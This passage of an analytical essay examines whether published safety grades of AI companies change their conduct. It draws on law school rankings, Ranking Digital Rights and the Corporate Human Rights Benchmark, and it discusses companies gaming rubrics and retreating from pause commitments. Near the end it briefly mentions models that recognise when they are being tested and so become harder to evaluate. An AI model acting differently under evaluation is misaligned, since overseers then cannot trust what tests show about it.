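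But a company can also rewrite its documents to match the rubric without changing its practices, and a rater who reads only the documents can't tell whether the practices have changed. Wang and colleagues point out that in the White House study, companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. A company that already protected its model weights could have gained up to three of the 30 points by describing how. The description would have given outsiders useful information without making the weights any safer.

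### How law schools adapted to their ranking

The best-known research on how organisations respond to being ranked is about American law schools. In 2007 the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described how the annual *U.S. News & World Report* rankings affected the schools. They used the term "reactivity" for people changing their behaviour because someone is measuring it.

The rankings were partly self-fulfilling. A school that dropped a few places, perhaps because of a trivial difference in the data, could lose strong applicants and become somewhat weaker as a result. The ranking also combined many different qualities into one number, which Espeland and Sauder call commensuration. This made schools easy to compare, but it drew attention away from anything the number didn't include.

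Law schools broke their rank down into its components, worked out which ones they could control, and set targets for students' test scores and grades. Some put students with low scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out of its averages at the time. The Spokane Journal of Business article *Law schools try to bend published rankings, study finds* reports that other schools changed their goals to suit the ranking without manipulating their statistics. Schools that trained public-interest lawyers or served disadvantaged students had to compromise their mission or accept that people would no longer regard them as good schools.

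AI companies could reverse engineer a safety rubric with much less effort than law schools, which had to find students with better scores. A company can sometimes gain points by editing a sentence. SaferAI, for example, gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Keeping the rubric secret would make this harder, but then companies wouldn't know what to improve and nobody could check the grade.

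The self-fulfilling prophecy probably matters less for AI. Applicants use rankings to choose a law school, so a school loses students when its rank falls. Most customers presumably choose an AI model for its abilities and price, so a C for safety may do the company very little harm.

### How AI companies have responded to raters

AI developers have responded most clearly to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the May 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on its 100 indicators. The average score rose to 58, from 37 the previous October, largely because developers disclosed information they had not made public before. The researchers had written the criteria themselves, so this response didn't depend on a government text. The improvement may not have lasted. The average was about 41 in 2025, although the team had redesigned the indicators by then.

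Several companies have also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five of the eight companies in the December 2025 index took part, and presented this as a first. Five of nine took part in the July 2026 edition. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part "shows that they care".

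Tegmark has an obvious interest in believing that the grades change what companies do, and the Axios article gives no example of a policy that changed. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its survey, so even a company that cared only about its grade would answer.

The July 2026 index could lead to better evidence, because in it the Future of Life Institute tells each company how to raise its next score "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice asks for a document, such as the full safety framework that Mistral and DeepSeek are each advised to publish. Other advice would change who makes decisions, such as the recommendation that OpenAI's leaders give up their ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. The next edition will show whether companies mostly take the advice they can satisfy by writing something.

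The index already contains examples of companies that wrote good documents but did little to carry them out. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework. Meta's written whistleblowing policy also scored reasonably well, but the institute said that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. xAI had published thresholds without any procedure linking a breach to a deployment decision. Both companies would have received credit under a rubric based only on whether a company had a whistleblowing policy or a set of thresholds.

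Mistral disputed the rubric, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. The public-interest law schools had a similar problem, and Meta could have made much the same objection to the UK practices in 2023. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the framework it promised at Seoul, since Meta releases the weights of many of its models and has published its framework.

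Google responded differently when British lawmakers accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. It accepted the commitments and argued that it had complied. This is consistent with companies finding it harder to reject a government's criteria than a think tank's, but two cases can't establish that pattern. Google had also signed the commitments, which may explain why it didn't reject them.

The most promising sign that a grade taken from government guidance influences companies concerns capability scaling. In October 2023 the Leverhulme review marked down five companies that had no published policy on it. All five had a safety framework by December 2025. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI were already preparing their policies when the review came out, and all five promised a framework at Seoul seven months later. The Future of Life Institute also links the more recent updates to approaching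 legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. The grade may have added some pressure, but the Seoul promise and the new laws could explain the change without it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they have done about each part of it. This would help outsiders work out whether a company had changed its behaviour or was describing things it would have done anyway.

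### The retreat from promises to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, although the commitment had helped its score in the Leverhulme review and IAPS had recommended it to other companies. By July OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided such commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

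Anthropic dropped the promise even though raters had praised it. It still had the highest overall grade in the July index, as it had before, and led five of the six domains. The institute told the company to reverse the change, but a company that is already ahead has little competitive reason to do so.

The change would have lowered Anthropic's score on the UK practices only slightly. If Anthropic lost both points for preparing to pause and kept all its others, its 2023 score would fall from 82% to just under 80%. Its grade would drop from a B to a C, but it would still be ahead of the other five companies.

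A pause is probably the most expensive promise in these frameworks, because a company that stops while its competitors continue may lose customers and investment. Some companies now make their pledge depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, one of the institute's reviewers, linked the retreat to a more extreme race to build capable models. Competition seems to have lowered safety standards in this case, although raters rely on it to raise them. A grade is more likely to change something that requires less sacrifice, such as whether a company publishes a model card on time.

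The retreat also makes companies' own frameworks less useful as yardsticks. A company that promises to pause and then carries on has broken its word, but if it deletes the promise first, it can carry on and still comply fully with its framework. In California, a company may now face a penalty for breaking its published framework, which gives it another reason to remove promises it might not keep.

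A government text is harder to weaken than a company's own framework because no single company can rewrite it. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds still stands, whatever the frameworks now say. But a company can loosen that promise by moving its thresholds, so raters should keep old versions of each framework and report what the company has removed since the last grade.

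### What ten years of Ranking Digital Rights showed

Raters in other fields have a longer record. Ranking Digital Rights, which began as a programme at the think tank New America, has scored technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression since 2015. Like most AI raters, it relies on what companies publish. It takes its standards partly from the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and partly from the Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google and Facebook.

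The first index already seemed to have some effect. New America's *Ranking—and Improving—Digital Rights* reports that Facebook had lost points because its report on government requests didn't make clear which services it covered. After the researchers finalised their data, Facebook updated the report to name several services. Microsoft published its first data on requests to restrict content in the same period. The timing doesn't prove that the index caused either change, but Facebook's update directly addressed the problem for which it had lost points.

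Kogen's *From Statistics to Stories* (2024) provides stronger evidence, based on an evaluation of the index in 2018. The index then covered 22 companies, 15 of which discussed their preliminary results with the raters. Kogen interviewed representatives of 12 companies, including one that wasn't in the ranking. Eight said they had changed their disclosures to match what Ranking Digital Rights recommended. Kogen concluded that the index was influencing companies, but that it was unclear how much.

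These answers warrant some caution. Companies that agreed to an interview probably cared more about the index than those that didn't. Ranking Digital Rights also hired Kogen itself, for an evaluation required by one of its funders, the US State Department. Still, eight companies directly attributed changes in their disclosures to a rater whose criteria came partly from soft law, which is better evidence of influence than a rising score.

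Kogen also interviewed 14 civil society organisations, since campaigners can turn a score into public pressure. In Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements* (2022), Kogen explains that journalists often see activists as biased, and that citing a credible index can make a complaint look more objective. One organisation said the index had made its advice or threats to companies more credible. Kogen found that the groups trusted the data partly because the index was based on internationally accepted standards and its methods were rigorous and open. This supports the idea that raters borrow legitimacy from the standards they use, though a rater may gain more from a UN text than from a list by one British department.

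Seven of the organisations knew about the index and thought it highly relevant to their work, but had made only superficial use of it. It contained more than 10,000 data points, and small groups with overworked staff didn't know where to start. Several wanted the raters to pick out the best stories for them. Raters who publish hundreds of scores for AI companies face the same problem, because that much detail makes a grade easier to check but harder for campaigners to use.

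Scores improved slowly. Ranking Digital Rights' *2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018) found that 17 of the 22 companies had raised their scores in at least one area, a low standard given that the index had 35 indicators. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) reported small gains in transparency, particularly at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, but a "concerning inertia" overall.

A better score also didn't necessarily mean better treatment of users. Kogen notes that the index graded companies on whether they told users when their posts were removed, but set no standard for which posts companies should remove. A company with harmful rules could score well by explaining them clearly.

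### The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark is the closest parallel to the Leverhulme review, because its raters also turned a non-binding official text, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, into a rubric. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011, and the first ranking came out in 2017. The benchmark covers large companies in sectors with serious human rights risks, such as clothing, farming and mining.

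The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024) compares each company's first assessment with its latest one between 2018 and 2023, using 96 elements that stayed comparable. It finds that 64% of companies improved and 36% stagnated or got worse. About half of the companies that improved met no more than an extra 10% of the requirements.

| Area | Average share of requirements met | Change since first assessment |
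|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 38% | +6 points |
| Board-level accountability | 21% | +7 points |
| Human rights in management systems | 30% | +7 points |
| Due diligence | About 25% | +4 points |
| Remedies and complaints | 28% | +6 points |
| Practices that prevent harm | 15% | +4 points |

Companies scored highest on written policies and lowest on practices. Only 12% had purchasing practices in line with human rights, up one percentage point. These practices matter because a buyer that demands low prices and fast delivery gives factory managers a reason to neglect safety and underpay workers. *The Need to Move From Process to Impact* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2024) sums up the results as "process outweighs impact" and notes that almost half of the companies identified human rights risks but only 16% acted on what they found.

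However, changes on paper may be a first step towards changes in conduct. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that companies that did more to build human rights into their management systems also tended to improve in other areas, and that this accounted for 47% of the variation in those other improvements. Training staff and assigning responsibility may have led to better practices, or companies that took human rights seriously may have improved both their systems and their practices.

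Some companies also say that ratings influenced them. Hershey told the alliance that it considered gaps "identified by raters and rankers" when it revised its human rights policies. Coles, an Australian retailer, said it used benchmarks like this one to increase its impact. It described paying for audits of high-risk suppliers, which is a change in conduct, but did not say that the benchmark had caused it. The alliance chose both companies as examples of leading practice, so their accounts may not be typical.

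Contact with raters or investors seems to go along with improvement. Of the fastest-improving companies, 90% had answered the researchers' questions at least twice. Companies that investors had approached about human rights improved 15% faster than the others. But a company that plans to improve is more likely to answer questions, and investors may have chosen companies they expected to listen.

The 2026 results look better. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* reports that 80% of companies improved, while the rest, including several former top performers, stagnated or fell back. The share of companies whose boards reviewed human rights strategy rose from 47% to 75%. But only 10% assessed whether their business model created human rights risks. Although 87% wrote human rights into their suppliers' contracts, only 39% committed to responsible purchasing.

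Comparing recent scores with earlier ones is risky because the alliance changed its method in October 2024. According to Business Fights Poverty, 82% of companies scored below 30 out of 100 in an earlier round. In 2026, even the lowest-scoring sector, car manufacturing, met 44% of the requirements on average. The alliance also now reports scores in five areas instead of seven, and practices that prevent harm no longer have their own area.

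Laws may explain some of the improvement too. *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (Cole, 2026) reports that companies based in five European countries averaged 51.8 out of 100 for due diligence, compared with 34.1 for American companies. An expert at the alliance suggested that European companies were keeping up with what people expected of them, and possibly with stricter regulation. The benchmark compares ranked companies with their own past, not with similar unranked companies, so its trends can't show how much the ranking contributed.

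*Ranking for human rights?* argues that the benchmark gives commitments and procedures as much importance as effects on people, and that this can shape what companies think their responsibilities are. Most of the public criticism has concerned highly ranked companies whose operations harmed people. After the Brumadinho dam disaster in Brazil in January 2019, the organisers withdrew the mine's owner, Vale, from the benchmark, as *De-contextualized Corporate Human Rights Benchmarks* notes. The clothing company Next complained instead that the method didn't fully account for what it was doing in its supply chain.

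Companies can now also get professional help with their scores. *How your human rights and ESG benchmarking scores may be improved*, a guide from the law firm White & Case, covers both this benchmark and Ranking Digital Rights. Such advice may lead a company to fix a real gap or just to describe itself better.

### How much of this applies to AI

The older rankings give AI raters some reason to expect that companies will engage with them and publish more, but much less reason to expect quick changes in costly practices. AI also differs from the fields those rankings cover in ways that make the effects of grading harder to measure.

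There are very few frontier AI companies. The human rights benchmark has covered 244 companies, so its organisers can look for patterns across sectors and over time. The Future of Life Institute grades nine, so one company's new policy can noticeably change the average. But the small number also lets raters follow each company closely and ask what led to a particular decision.

AI risks also change faster than the risks covered by the human rights benchmark. Unpaid wages and forced labour were much the same problems in 2023 as in 2018, so 96 elements of that benchmark could stay comparable over that period. The UK's 2023 practices for AI already don't cover models that recognise when they are being tested, so a company could raise its score on those practices every year while its models became harder to evaluate.

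Outsiders can also see less of what AI companies do than of what clothing companies do. Workers, unions and journalists can sometimes contradict what a clothing company says about its factories. Researchers can test an AI model after its release, but they usually can't see how the company uses unreleased models, how well it protects their weights, or whether its safety staff can stop a launch. Critics of the human rights benchmark could also point to disasters at highly ranked companies. AI raters want to find weak safeguards before a catastrophe reveals them, so they can't rely on disasters to show which grades were wrong.

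Raters can still measure some conduct directly, as one researcher did in February 2024 by sending test reports to the White House signatories. Repeating that test would show whether the companies had become better at receiving reports, regardless of their written policies. To find out whether the published scores had helped, a rater would also need to send the same reports to similar, ungraded companies.
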